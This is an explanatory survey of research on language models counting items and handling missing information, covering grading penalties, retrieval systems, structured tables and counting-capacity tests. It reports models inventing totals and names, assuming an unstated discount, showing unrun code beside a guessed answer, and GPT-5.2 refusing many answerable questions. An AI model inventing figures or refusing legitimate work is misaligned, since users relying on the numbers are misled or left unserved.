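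Their remedy is to deduct points for errors and to state the deduction in the question. The test names a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that answers can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points, which is more than zero exactly when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 50% the penalty is 1 point, for 75% it is 3 and for 90% it is 9. (The 2025 paper gives 2 for the middle case, which is a slip, since its own formula gives 3.) Giving a fraction t of a point for abstaining, with no penalty for errors, creates the same incentive.

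In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the same team (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) showed that ordinary grading can penalize a useful safeguard. They had four leading models answer 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so a ranking by accuracy would have favored the models without the safeguard. The same safeguard would have caught ChatGPT Auto's totals for GE Aerospace.

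### GPT-5 guesses and GPT-5.2 refuses

GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but scores only half as much on the short texts at 128,000 tokens. Bertsch and colleagues trace this to refusals, in which the model describes the task as impossible or intractable. They report how often each model attempted the questions at 256,000 tokens and how often its attempts were right. The remaining rows follow from those figures:

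| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 83% | 32% |
| Right, out of those attempted | 44.5% | 52.8% |
| Right, out of all questions | 36.9% | 16.9% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 46.1% | 15.1% |
| Right minus wrong, per 100 questions | −9.1 | +1.8 |

GPT-5's accuracy is more than twice GPT-5.2's, but GPT-5.2 scores higher if each error subtracts a point. The two models tie at a deduction of about 0.65 points per error, which corresponds to wanting an answer only if it is at least 39% likely to be right. GPT-5 therefore suits someone who would want an answer that is only 30% likely to be right, and GPT-5.2 suits someone who wants at least even odds.

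Bertsch and colleagues regard most of the refusals as a failing. They accept that some caution is appropriate on questions that models find hard, but they think GPT-5.2 would probably score better, perhaps much better, if it attempted more of them. They also point out that GPT-5.2 does very well on OpenAI's own test of long prompts, where it has to find a particular earlier passage among similar ones, so it's unlikely that the model simply can't handle so much text.

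They are probably right about the score. GPT-5.2 would match GPT-5's accuracy if it correctly answered only 29% of the questions it refused. But it would also give more than two wrong answers for each additional right one, and its score with a one-point penalty for wrong answers would drop from +1.8 to about −26.

The opposing view is that GPT-5.2 helped its users by refusing, even though refusals lower its Oolong score. This follows from OpenAI's position that errors are worse than abstentions. After a refusal, users know that the count is still missing and can split up the list or run a program. They get no such warning with a wrong count, and more than half of GPT-5's answers at this length were wrong.

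The figures support this view only weakly. A model that refused every question would score 0, and GPT-5.2's +1.8 is hardly better. With 400 questions at each length, that score means about seven more right answers than wrong ones. With the three-point penalty for a 75% threshold, GPT-5.2 would score −28 and GPT-5 −101, both worse than refusing everything. GPT-5.2 also doesn't seem particularly good at choosing which questions to attempt, since it refused two thirds of them and still got nearly half of the rest wrong. A flat penalty is also crude for counts, because if the true count is 700, it penalizes an answer of 699 as much as an answer of 200.

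The historian's chatbot had no access to the archive, so the only honest answer was to decline. Training that makes models less willing to abstain does the most harm in cases like that, where a needed number is missing. Oolong prompts contain everything needed for the count, so a refusal means only that the model won't or can't do the counting. That is still better than a guess for someone who is going to rely on the number. A model that can run code can do better than either by classifying the texts one at a time and letting a program add them up.

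## Counting over collections too large to read: retrieval systems

Oolong questions include the whole collection in the prompt. A year of customer complaints or a library of scientific papers is often too large for that, so developers put a search engine between the collection and the model, a setup called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). RAG is good at finding a fact in one document, but it breaks counting because the model never receives most of the collection.

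### How a retrieval system answers a question

Before it receives any questions, a retrieval system splits the documents into passages and indexes them. For each passage it usually computes an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. When a question arrives, the system computes its embedding, ranks the passages by similarity and copies the best matches into the prompt. The model then writes its answer from those passages. Many systems also match keywords, but they still pass only the top-ranked passages to the model, and the developer usually sets the number of passages in advance.

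OpenAI's file-search tool for developers splits files into 800-token passages by default and gives the model at most 20 of them. Neighboring passages overlap by 400 tokens, so a complaint in the middle of a long file can appear in two of the 20, and a model that counts passages will count it twice.

People who upload files to a chatbot may not realize that they are using a retrieval system. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, ChatGPT Enterprise puts up to 110,000 tokens of uploaded text into the prompt and leaves the rest in a search index. If a single file is longer than that, the model gets the beginning of the file plus whatever passages the search finds. ChatGPT Enterprise normally analyzes spreadsheets with Python, which can count every row, but it treats the same table in a JSON file as ordinary text unless the user asks for code. The guide covers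 OpenAI's GPT and o-series models, so newer products may have different limits.

### Why 18 of 20 is not a count

Suppose a company has indexed 5,000 complaints, and 600 of them (12%) are about late delivery. A manager asks what share are about late delivery. The system fetches the 20 complaints that best match the question, and 18 of them are about late delivery, so the model might answer 90%.

That figure measures how well the search works. A good search would fetch about 18 relevant complaints whether the archive held 60 of them or 3,000. The software chose the 20 complaints because they matched the question, so they are not a fair sample. A random sample of 400 complaints would be much better, since a model that classified them correctly would usually give an estimate within about three percentage points of 12%.

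The count of 18 is only a lower bound, and here it covers 3% of the 600. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text*, describe the problem as a mismatch between "find one" and "find all". Search engines are suited to "find one", and a fixed limit on passages leads to systematic undercounting when a question requires "find all". A model can also overcount. If it has the total of 5,000 complaints and applies its 90%, it reports 4,500, which is 7.5 times the correct count.

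The model also needs a source for the 5,000. A fetched passage might contain a total, such as a memo with the number of complaints received last year. That total is grounded, but it may be for the wrong year. For a well-known public collection, the model may have learned the total in training. Otherwise, any total it gives is invented.

A retrieval system that seems to count well on public data may owe its score to the model's memory, and do much worse on a company's private files. *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (Koshorek, Granot and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3 on questions that combined facts from Wikipedia's pages on the 22 men's football World Cups up to 2022. With no documents, o3 got 71% right, and with a retrieval system and an instruction to use only the passages supplied, it got 68%. On questions about 350 fictional hotels, which no model could have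 learned about, o3 got 5% right without documents.

### How plain retrieval scores on counting questions

*Benchmark for Structured Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Perovskite Photovoltaics* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) reports one of the largest tests, with an index of 158,274 passages from 25,662 papers on a type of solar cell. Eighty of its 755 questions asked how many papers reported a particular combination of materials. The model, Qwen3-14B, got eight passages per question and answered none of the 80 correctly under any of four search methods. On questions that drew on many papers, the search found less than 5% of the papers needed. A count had to be exactly right to be marked correct. For most papers the index held only the abstract, so even a system that read every passage would have missed some papers.

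*Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced GlobalQA, a benchmark of 13,000 questions about more than 2,000 real résumés. About a sixth of the questions ask for counts, and the others ask for maximums, minimums, rankings and lists such as a top ten. The retrieval systems fetched 20 résumés at a time, but 43% of the questions needed more than 20. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the best existing method averaged 1.51 over all question types, and the researchers' own system, GlobalRAG, averaged 6.63.

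However, GlobalRAG scored only 0.01 on count questions with that model, below plain retrieval's 0.93, even though it includes a counting tool. Its higher average came from the other question types. The tool can count only the résumés that the search has fetched, and the search was poor. For a question that needs exactly 20 résumés, plain retrieval's average document score of about 8 out of 100 would mean that fewer than two of the 20 it fetched were right. The best counting score with the 14-billion-parameter model was 2.33, from a method called FLARE. FLARE's document score on those questions was 0.00, so its few correct counts were presumably lucky guesses.

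As with Oolong, these scores don't show whether a wrong answer was an undercount or relied on an invented total.

A model can also notice that it lacks the information. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Amin (2026) indexed the risk sections of American company filings and asked a model five questions about the whole collection, such as which audit firm serves the most companies. Amin asked each question three times, giving the model eight of the 508,714 passages and telling it to answer only from them. None of the 15 attempts was correct, but Amin reports that the model said the answer wasn't there instead of guessing. Retrieval leaves out information needed for a count, and whether the model then invents a total depends on the model and its instructions.

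One of Koshorek and colleagues' World Cup questions, which asked for the average number of goals per tournament, shows a failure that is harder to notice. The passages covered only 13 of the 22 tournaments, so the model added up 1,739 goals, divided by 13 and answered 133.8. The correct average is 123.64. The model took the 13 from the passages it had rather than inventing it, but the question required all 22 tournaments. Another system, which filled the prompt with as many pages as would fit, had only eight tournaments but came closer, at 119.25. If asked for the total number of goals, the two systems would have answered 1,739 and 954, when the correct figure is about 2,720.

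### What the scores at a million documents measure

*Scalable RAG* (Hasson, Chakravarty and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for plain retrieval over much larger collections: 28.5 with 100,000 documents, 21.0 with 500,000 and 24.0 with 1 million. All three scores come from the same 100 questions, which require chaining a few facts, such as finding out who runs a company and then where that person graduated, so they don't measure counting. The researchers enlarged the collection by adding unrelated Wikipedia articles. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, with partial credit allowed, and the scores are percentages. With 100 questions, the margin of error is roughly eight points either way, so the three scores don't establish a trend.

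They tested counts, averages and similar questions on far smaller collections, the fictional hotels from Koshorek and colleagues. Plain retrieval scored 30.8 on 50 hotels and 14.0 on 350. The two sets have different questions, but one would expect a fall when a fixed number of passages has to represent seven times as many hotels.

### Letting a query do the counting

A better approach is to have a model read every document once, before anyone asks a question, and record the facts in a table. Software can then count the rows. S-RAG, a system by Koshorek and colleagues, works this way. A model proposes the table's columns after looking at 12 sample documents and 10 sample questions. It then reads each document separately and fills in one row, and ordinary code checks that each value has the right type. The model later translates each question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases.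 The database runs the query, and the model puts the result into words.

For the 5,000 complaints, one column might be `late_delivery`, with "yes" or "no" in each row. The manager's question becomes two queries:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM complaints WHERE late_delivery = 'yes';
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM complaints;
```

Suppose the model recognized 570 of the 600 complaints about late delivery and wrongly marked 22 of the other 4,400. The first query returns 592 and the second returns 5,000, so the answer is 11.8%, close to the true 12%. The model made 5,000 separate judgments and the database counted them, so the model never had to keep a running count or supply a total.

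Hasson and colleagues don't build a table in advance. When a question arrives, their model writes a text pattern, and software runs it over all the documents and saves the matches as a named set that later steps can count, combine or average. A model therefore doesn't have to read every document. Without the saved sets, the score on 50 hotels fell from 71.7 to 38.4. The version for very large collections also guards against the 18-of-20 mistake. If a search matches too many documents, the software may show the model a preview, but the model cannot use that preview as a set to count.

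Both teams tested their systems on the 350 hotels, with these results out of 100:

| System | Koshorek and colleagues | Hasson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 33.1 | 14.0 |
| As many pages as fit in the prompt | 47.3 | not tested |
| S-RAG, columns proposed by a model | 51.8 | 46.6 |
| S-RAG, columns written by people | 89.9 | not tested |
| ScalableRAG, no preparation | not tested | 56.0 |
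| ScalableRAG, light index | not tested | 62.4 |

The teams used different models and judges, so their scores are only roughly comparable. Still, the choice of columns clearly matters, since columns that people wrote in just a few hours raised S-RAG's score by 38 points.

A bad table can give worse results than no table. On financial reports, which are much longer and more complex than hotel pages, S-RAG with model-written columns scored 23, while plain retrieval scored 60. Those questions seldom needed more than one report, which suits retrieval. Zhu and colleagues object more generally that tables take a lot of resources to build, are often poor in quality, and can only answer questions that someone anticipated. For example, the manager's question about late delivery can't be written as a query if nobody made a column for it.

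Han and colleagues also let their model query a table of solar-cell measurements. Its score on count questions rose from 0% to 40% for papers up to 2021 and to 42% for later ones. The researchers had computed the correct answers from the same table, so the test measures whether the model could write the right query but not whether the table was accurate.

### Errors that leave a trail

A wrong value in a table can produce a wrong answer. In one of Koshorek and colleagues' tables, a vague column description led the model to store two companies' capital spending as "1", when one had spent a million and the other a billion, so any average that uses both is meaningless. Documents can also be missing from the table, for example because a scan was unreadable. A customer who complains by email and again by web form may appear in two rows.

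Small rates of misreading do the most damage to rare categories. Suppose k of N documents have a property, and the model recognizes a fraction r of them but wrongly marks a fraction f of the others. The tally will then be about

k × r + (N − k) × f

In the late-delivery example, r is 95% and f is 0.5%, and the errors nearly cancel. But if only 20 of the 5,000 complaints are about a rude driver, the same error rates give 19 correct marks and about 25 false ones, for a tally of about 44, more than double the true count.

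The query can be wrong even if the table is right. On questions about trends, Han and colleagues' model needed medians, but their database software had no function for them. The model used averages instead and scored only 5% to 6%. Amin asked which place of incorporation was most common among the subsidiaries in his filings. A system that queried a network of linked records correctly answered Delaware, but gave the count as 2,415 instead of 62,504, because its query had grouped the subsidiaries by company and the count was for only one company. Queries also often limit the number of rows they return. One company's hundreds of subsidiaries can fill the limit, and the model may then report that the other companies have none.

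All six of the false statements that Amin's scoring flagged came from SQL queries that merged different people with the same surname. He had improved the model's description of the database, but this made the problem worse because the model began answering questions it had previously declined.

Someone who doubts the count of 592 complaints can list the 592 rows, open the letters behind them and find the 22 that don't belong. They can also check a random batch of the "no" rows to estimate how many complaints the model missed, compare the number of rows with the number of files to find missing documents, and read the query itself. Hasson and colleagues' software reports how many documents it scanned and how many yielded a value. It can guarantee that a count covers every document matching the pattern, but not that the pattern captures what the user meant.

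If a chatbot invents a total of 4,500 complaints about late delivery, nobody can find the ones it counted by mistake, because it didn't count any. The only way to correct the figure is to count the complaints.

### A public consultation that people checked

The British government has used a similar method on real responses from the public and had people check the results. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a consultation by the Department for Work and Pensions on health and disability benefits. Consult, a tool the incubator built, proposes a list of themes for each question, which officials edit and approve. A language model then assigns themes to each response separately, and software tallies the themes. The number of responses is known from the start, so the model doesn't have to supply a total.

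In the main check, reviewers read 70,738 responses, one reviewer per response, and left Consult's themes unchanged in 73% of them. In the rest, they added 19,047 theme labels and removed 6,498. If the reviewers were right, Consult's tallies were too low overall by about one label for every six responses.

The order of the themes changed little when the reviewers' labels replaced Consult's. Themes moved by half a place on average, and only four of 140 moved by more than two places. The incubator argues that policymakers need to know which themes are most common more than they need exact numbers, and the tallies worked well for that purpose. But this comparison left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of the responses to a question, whose tallies false labels would distort most.

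The incubator also reports that Consult agreed with reviewers more than reviewers agreed with each other. In an earlier round, two people independently checked the same responses and ended up with identical themes 65% of the time. This comparison favors Consult because everyone started from its labels. A reviewer differed from Consult only by making a change, while two reviewers differed if either made a change the other didn't. The median check took 19 seconds, and people labeling the responses from scratch might well have agreed with Consult less often.

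*Evaluating ChatGPT in Qualitative Thematic Analysis With Human Researchers* compares theme frequencies in a much smaller collection, 30 Japanese interviews about "sacred moments" in medical care. Both ChatGPT and the researchers consistently identified themes that appeared in more than 25 interviews. They were less consistent on themes that appeared in fewer than nine, so rare themes are hard for people to count too.

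### Looking up a count that already exists

Sometimes a database already holds the total, so nobody needs to count. Wikidata, a free database that supports Wikipedia, is a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things and their properties. In *Leveraging Knowledge Graphs to Mitigate Counting Hallucinations*, Darari, Ongris and colleagues (2025) found 169 Wikidata properties that hold counts, such as a person's number of children or a bank's number of branches.

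The first example is the singer Neneh Cherry, who has three children. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, answered four and listed names for the children. It had invented both the number and the names, although a list of names usually makes a count easier to check. Claude Sonnet 4 also answered four.

The researchers then tested DeepSeek-V3 on 1,000 such questions. It answered 14.1% correctly from memory, and 77.6% when software looked up the person or thing in Wikidata and put the stored facts into the prompt. When the researchers supplied the correct Wikidata entry themselves, it answered 99.1% correctly, so nearly all the remaining errors came from looking up the wrong entry, such as someone else with the same name. Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, went from 2.6% to 98.6%, so copying a stored count takes very little ability.

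A stored count can be right even when the underlying list is incomplete. If Wikidata named only two of a singer's three children, a query that counted the names would return two, while the value of the "number of children" property could be three. Some organizations publish a total but keep the individual records private. But stored counts go out of date, for example when a bank closes branches and nobody updates its entry. The 99.1% doesn't reflect such errors, because the researchers also took their reference answers from Wikidata.

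## Counting identical symbols: what happens when the running count is lost

When software tallies the rows or a database stores the total, the model only has to copy a number. Otherwise it has to keep the count itself, and on real documents it can go wrong by, for example, misreading a complaint or skipping a row. Two Stanford researchers removed most of these sources of error by asking models to count copies of the letter "a". This task takes no knowledge or reading skill, so a wrong answer must come from counting or from reporting the count.

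### The Stable Counting Capacity test

*Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, May 2026) tests models by having them count how many times "a" occurs in a string such as "a, a, a, a". Dai and Fan told each model to return a single integer and switched off its tools. They call the greatest length a model can handle its Stable Counting Capacity.

The test starts at a length L of 32. Software generates 16 strings with random lengths between 0.8L and 1.2L, and averages the model's errors:

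average error = (|x̂₁ − x₁| + … + |x̂₁₆ − x₁₆|) / (16 × L)

Here x is a string's true length and x̂ is the model's answer. If the average error is below 5%, the test moves to longer strings; otherwise, it tries lengths between the longest that passed and the shortest that failed. Varying the lengths guards against guessing, because a model that always answered L would be off by about 10% on average.

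However, the rule allows small errors. At L = 2,000, a model can be off by almost 100 on average and still pass. Dai and Fan replaced it in a revised version, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), which tests every length from 1 upward and accepts only exact answers. The capacity is now the length that best separates shorter lengths, where the model is usually right, from longer ones, where it is usually wrong. Testing stops once it is clear that the model is right less than half the time beyond that length.

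| Model | May test (5% average error allowed) | Revised test (exact answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2,176 | 580 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 768 | 618 |
| GPT-5.4 | 608 | 208 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 152 |
| GPT-5 | 112 | 101 |
| o3 | 88 | 103 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | under 32 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not tested | 352 |
| Claude Fable 5 | not tested | 317 |
| Claude Opus 5 | not tested | 179 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | not tested | 96 |
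| Claude Sonnet 5 | not tested | 92 |

The revised figures for Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and DeepSeek were measured with reasoning off. Across 205 models, the median capacity was 50 and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on. Newer models are not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 counted to 618, but Opus 4.7 counted only to 158. Median capacity rose from 27 for models released in 2024 to 56 for those released in 2026, while the median context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, grew from 128,000 tokens to a million.

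Small differences in the table mean little, since five more scans of Gemini 3.7 Flash gave capacities between 290 and 394. Some models also ignored the instruction to give only a number. In one of Dai and Fan's later tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its counting in 400 of 460 replies, so written tallies may partly explain the high scores of some Claude models.

### What models answer after losing count

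Accuracy drops abruptly as length increases. Claude Fable 5 was right at least 80% of the time up to a length of 313, but at most 20% of the time by 345.

Dai and Fan's May version reports that models past their counting limit often jumped to numbers such as 1,000, 2,000 or, most commonly, 500, even when the true count was far from these. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, made its first error at 27 letters and then kept answering 60, and later 100. Dai and Fan compare successful counting to counting on fingers. In their account, the model has a limited supply of internal states that stand for counts, and when these run out it gives a plausible number instead. Such an answer is an invented total, even though every letter was in the prompt.

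The revised version complicates this account, because many wrong answers still depended on the text. Of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 errors past its limit, 32 were exactly 100 too low. When Dai and Fan asked only for the last digit, the model was right for 233 of 240 strings, at lengths up to 479, so it had kept most of the count and dropped a hundred. It made the same error when it answered in words, giving "one hundred ninety-seven" for 297, so writing the number in digits didn't cause the error. The model may have lost the hundred in its reasoning, which the test didn't examine. Other errors did cluster at fixed round numbers, whatever the true length.

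The two columns of the table suggest that models differ in what happens after they lose the exact count. A single wild answer is enough to fail the May test, because at L = 88, one answer of 500 among the 16 adds 29 percentage points to the average error. The longest strings in o3's last passing round had about 106 letters, close to its exact limit of 103, so it seems to have gone badly wrong almost as soon as it lost count. Claude Opus 4 lost the exact count at around 580 but stayed within 5% up to 2,176. In that range its answers were usually wrong but close, which looks like miscounting rather than falling back on a stock number. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different string lengths and output limits.

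### Looking for the count inside the model

Dai and Fan also examined activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. In Gemma 3 27B, a simple formula could recover the count from these numbers, but only up to the length at which the model's answers became wrong. When the researchers took activations from a string of a different length and inserted them while the model was processing a string of ten, its answer moved toward the other string's count. These activations therefore help produce the answer, at least within the range where the model counts correctly.

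Restoring a lost count proved much harder. The supplement, *The Limits of Exact State Tracking in Language Models*, describes 40 attempts to move the activations back to where the formula placed the correct count, none of which produced the correct answer. The formula could detect the count but evidently captured only part of what the model needed to output it.

The revised version covers six open models and finds that some information about the count survives past the limit but no longer reaches the answer. Readings from the early layers still rose with the true count, although in five of the models they rose at only 30% to 50% of the rate below the limit. Readings from the last layer fell as the true count rose. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) also places the fault late in the process, attributing counting failures to a mismatch between how a model stores a count and how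 its output layer reads it. It repairs the mismatch by changing nine rows of that layer.

These experiments don't explain why Gemma answered 60. "Falls back on a plausible number" describes the answers well, but nobody has traced how the model produces the number. The open models also start miscounting within a few dozen items, so experiments on them can't show what happens when a closed model's count of 400 items comes out exactly 100 short.

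### How a model keeps track of a line

Models also count without being asked. Some of their training text has lines of fixed width, and to predict where such a line breaks, a model has to track how many characters the line already contains. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this for widths from 15 to 150 characters.

The researchers found ten features that each respond to a range of line lengths. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, so the mix of active features indicates the position in the line. The ranges widen at higher counts. Several parts of the model together estimate the length, roughly by multiplying the number of tokens since the last line break by four, the average number of characters per token, and then correcting for unusually long or short tokens. To test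 whether the model used this estimate, the researchers replaced the activations for a 42-character line with ones typical of other lengths, which changed whether the model predicted a line break.

The character count read from an early layer was typically off by five characters. That is accurate enough to decide whether most words will fit on a line, but not to give an exact total. A model that answered a "how many" question from such an estimate would make larger errors on longer texts. The estimate resembles the approximate sense of number that people and many animals have, which also becomes less precise for larger quantities.

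This work doesn't explain the jumps to 500, because the model never had to state a number and the researchers didn't test beyond 150 characters. But the mechanism may be common. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) found that another model tracks the length of its own output with internal patterns that largely match those in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Models seldom count unless told to

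In *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zorzi and Testolin (2025) asked five models to say how many letters or words a string contained, and to write a letter or word a given number of times. The targets ranged from 10 to 100. Depending on the condition, the researchers told the model to number or mark the items, gave it no advice, allowed it to count only "in its mind", or forbade counting.

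Without advice, models almost never counted step by step. In the writing task, the researchers could check for this and found one clear case, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Errors grew with the length of the string, but the GPT and Gemini models stayed fairly close to the target. GPT-5's average error was about 5% without advice and 6% when counting was forbidden, so it could estimate a length without visibly counting. The instructions mattered much more for Meta's Llama 70B, whose average error was 21% when it was told to count explicitly and 132% when it was told not to.

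Written counting also has limits. GPT-4.1 set out a string of the word "storm" in six marked rows, with the last row labeled 60. It then wrote that there were seven rows, listed ten words for each and correctly added them up to get 70, although there was no seventh row. In another case, it copied the string wrongly and then counted the copy correctly.

Longer reasoning doesn't reliably help models count identical letters either. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off and found a median change in capacity of zero, though the models used a median of 224 times as many output tokens with reasoning on. They suggest that notes help little because nothing in the string distinguishes the 40th "a" from the 41st. If that is right, the results understate how well a model can count a list of companies, where it can number each name. But the open models they tested did worse when the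 target letter was mixed with others, so variety doesn't always make counting easier.

One reasoning trace in the supplement shows how hard it is to judge a written count. Given 96 letters, DeepSeek R1-0528 wrote that there were 96 because the string was "written with 16 groups of 6 or something", although the string had no groups. It later numbered the letters one by one and stopped at 96. The answer was right, but because the model had already written 96, the numbered list may have been a count or may only have confirmed an earlier estimate. Dai and Fan call the runaway reasoning in such traces "structural hallucination", which is another use of that phrase.

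### When the tally is right and the answer is wrong

A model can also count correctly and then report a different number, as in the procedural hallucinations that Karim and colleagues study. They formally define these as wrong answers to prompts that fully determine the right one. Taken literally, this definition also covers ordinary miscounts, because it doesn't require the model to have had the right value at any point. Their experiments provide the evidence that the model had the right value.

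The opening example is the number of r's in "strawberry". The model writes out the letters with a running tally, and the tally is correct. But as the written working gets longer, the final answer changes from 3 to 6 and then to 8. The researchers found that 6 and 8 were counts over all of the working, or a recent part of it, rather than stock numbers or counts for the word.

The main experiments use words instead of counts. A prompt gives one label the value "apple", adds filler text, gives another label the value "banana", and asks for the first value. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, usually answered wrongly. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's activations. When the model had wrongly chosen another word from the list of about 50 possible answers, the classifier found the right word in 74% of cases, against 2% by chance. With 512 tokens of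 filler, the right word was harder to recover, and the classifier found it in only 39% of cases.

With 1,024 tokens of filler, restating the correct value every 128 tokens raised the model's score from 0 to 399 out of 400. The researchers supplied that value, so the result shows that distance caused most of the errors, but it doesn't show that the model could find the value alone. The remedy is easier to apply to a written tally, since software can copy the last line next to where the model has to answer.

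Hou and colleagues saw something similar in the writing task. When QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, was told to count explicitly, it made 57 errors, most of them in copying its work into the final answer. In such cases, a reader who can see the model's working can find the correct number there, but a fallback value can't be corrected this way.

### Telling a miscount from a fallback value

The size of an error doesn't reveal what kind it is. Gemini 3.7 Flash could be off by 100 while still following the length of the string almost perfectly. A better test is to change the length and see whether the answer changes with it. If a model answers a₁ for a list of n₁ items and a₂ for a list of n₂, the ratio to look at is

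(a₂ − a₁) / (n₂ − n₁)

For a miscount the ratio is usually near 1. For a fallback value it is 0. These hypothetical answers show the difference:

| True count | Drifting miscount | Count with a lost hundred | Fallback value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 310 | 304 | 210 | 500 |
| 330 | 322 | 230 | 500 |
| 350 | 340 | 250 | 500 |
| Ratio, first row to last | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

A user could try this on a real document by deleting ten rows from a list and asking again. If the answer doesn't fall by about ten, the total probably isn't a count of the list. A drop of about ten shows that the answer depends on the text, but it doesn't prove that the model counted each item, because a good estimate would fall by about the same amount.

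It is often impossible to tell from a single answer how the model got its number. If a list has 310 items and the model answers 300, it may have counted but missed ten, estimated the length and rounded it, or fallen back on a number that happened to be close. Gemma's fallback value of 100 would be correct for a string of 100 letters.

Small numbers are just as ambiguous. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026), Llama 3.2 1B answered 8 for ten repeated tokens in all ten runs. The paper treats 8 as a preferred wrong answer, but judging from those runs alone, it could equally be a consistent undercount by two. Rerunning the prompt doesn't resolve this, since a model can give the same fallback value every time, making an invented total look confirmed.

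*Give the Model a Finger* (2026) asked models to count dots in images. Gemini 3.7 Flash was reliable up to about 150 dots, but beyond that its counts drifted too low.

### When the model can run code

A model that uses a program to count a string can still get the wrong total if it makes a mistake typing the string into the program. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a sequence into a tool call without counting it, and both copied it exactly only up to a few hundred items. Beyond that length, the program would accurately count a faulty copy. Letting the program read the original file avoids this.

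The program also has to count the right thing. Hou and colleagues asked GPT-5 for 30 programs that would count the letters or words in a string. Only 11 could handle both kinds of string without further instructions. Ten of those were always right, and the other was right half the time. Commas and spaces separate the letters in Dai and Fan's strings, so a program that counted characters instead of letters would return 286 for 96 copies of "a".

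Code in an answer doesn't show that the model ran it. In the May test, which allowed no tools, Mixtral 8x7B answered 30 and then gave a line of Python that would have counted the letters. The supplement lists this reply under formatting errors, but a reader could easily mistake the 30 for the program's output.

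## Word problems with a number removed

A string of 400 letters contains all the information needed to count it, but researchers have also tested models on problems that lack a needed number. They take a mathematics problem with one correct answer, delete a number or condition that the answer depends on, and check whether the model detects the omission. The researchers know exactly what they removed, so if the model still gives a definite answer, it must have supplied the missing input itself.

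### What counts as a missing premise

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define these problems by the number of answers that the text supports. Let P be the set of premises, Q the question, and F(P, Q) the set of answers to Q that follow logically from P. Removing one premise leaves a smaller set, P′. The result is a missing-premise problem if

|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1

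where the bars mean the number of answers in the set. The full problem has exactly one answer, and the shortened one has none or several. Deleting a detail that doesn't affect the answer, such as a shopkeeper's name, therefore doesn't count.

A competition problem used by Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, fits the definition well. A blackboard shows consecutive whole numbers starting at 1. Someone erases one of them, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The erased number must be 7. If the problem doesn't say where the numbers start, four different sets fit:

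| How many numbers | Range | Erased number |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27 to 44 | 37 |
| 35 | 18 to 52 | 21 |
| 52 | 10 to 61 | 40 |
| 69 | 1 to 69 | 7 |

Given the version without the starting point, one model invented a total of 18 numbers, worked out the range correctly from that total and answered 37. The same model with different training correctly replied that it didn't know, but its reason, that infinitely many sets would fit, was wrong.

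Fan and colleagues built four collections of such problems. The largest has 582 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, each with one number deleted. People then removed any that were still solvable. The second has 300 easier problems whose questions the researchers swapped between stories, so a story about cookies might end by asking how many pencils someone has. The third has 50 formulas with undefined variables, and the fourth has 58 harder competition problems.

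### Long reasoning that seldom ends in stopping

These are some of the results on GSM8K, with answer lengths in tokens:

| Model | Length, complete problem | Length, number deleted | Abstained when number deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
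| s1.1-32B | 1,896 | 5,024 | 16.0% |

The first two models answer without long reasoning, and they wrote slightly less when a number was missing. The four reasoning models wrote two to four times as much, and three of them abstained far less often than GPT-4o. The fourth, o1, has the highest abstention rate in the table, so reasoning at length doesn't necessarily make a model less likely to abstain. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025.

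Much of the extra text was hedging. DeepSeek-R1 used words such as "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" about 45 times per answer when a number was missing, compared with about four times when the problem was complete.

One problem gives the $19.50 that Kyle paid for last year's best-selling book and asks for the original price, without mentioning a discount. GPT-4o replied that the answer depends on the discount and requested it. DeepSeek-R1's second paragraph of reasoning pointed out the missing information, and its fourth said the price might be impossible to determine. The reasoning then raised 25% as a possible standard discount, but noted that the problem didn't specify one. It went on to consider whether an earlier question had given the discount, whether this was a trick question and whether the price included sales tax. After more than 30 paragraphs, the model settled on 25%, divided 19.50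 by 0.75 and answered $26.

The division is correct, and $26 is also the answer to the original GSM8K problem, in which the discount is 25%. DeepSeek-R1 may have partly memorized that problem in training, or it may have picked a common discount. Either way, the discount didn't come from the question, and a grader using the old answer key would have marked the answer right.

### "We need to know", then "let us assume"

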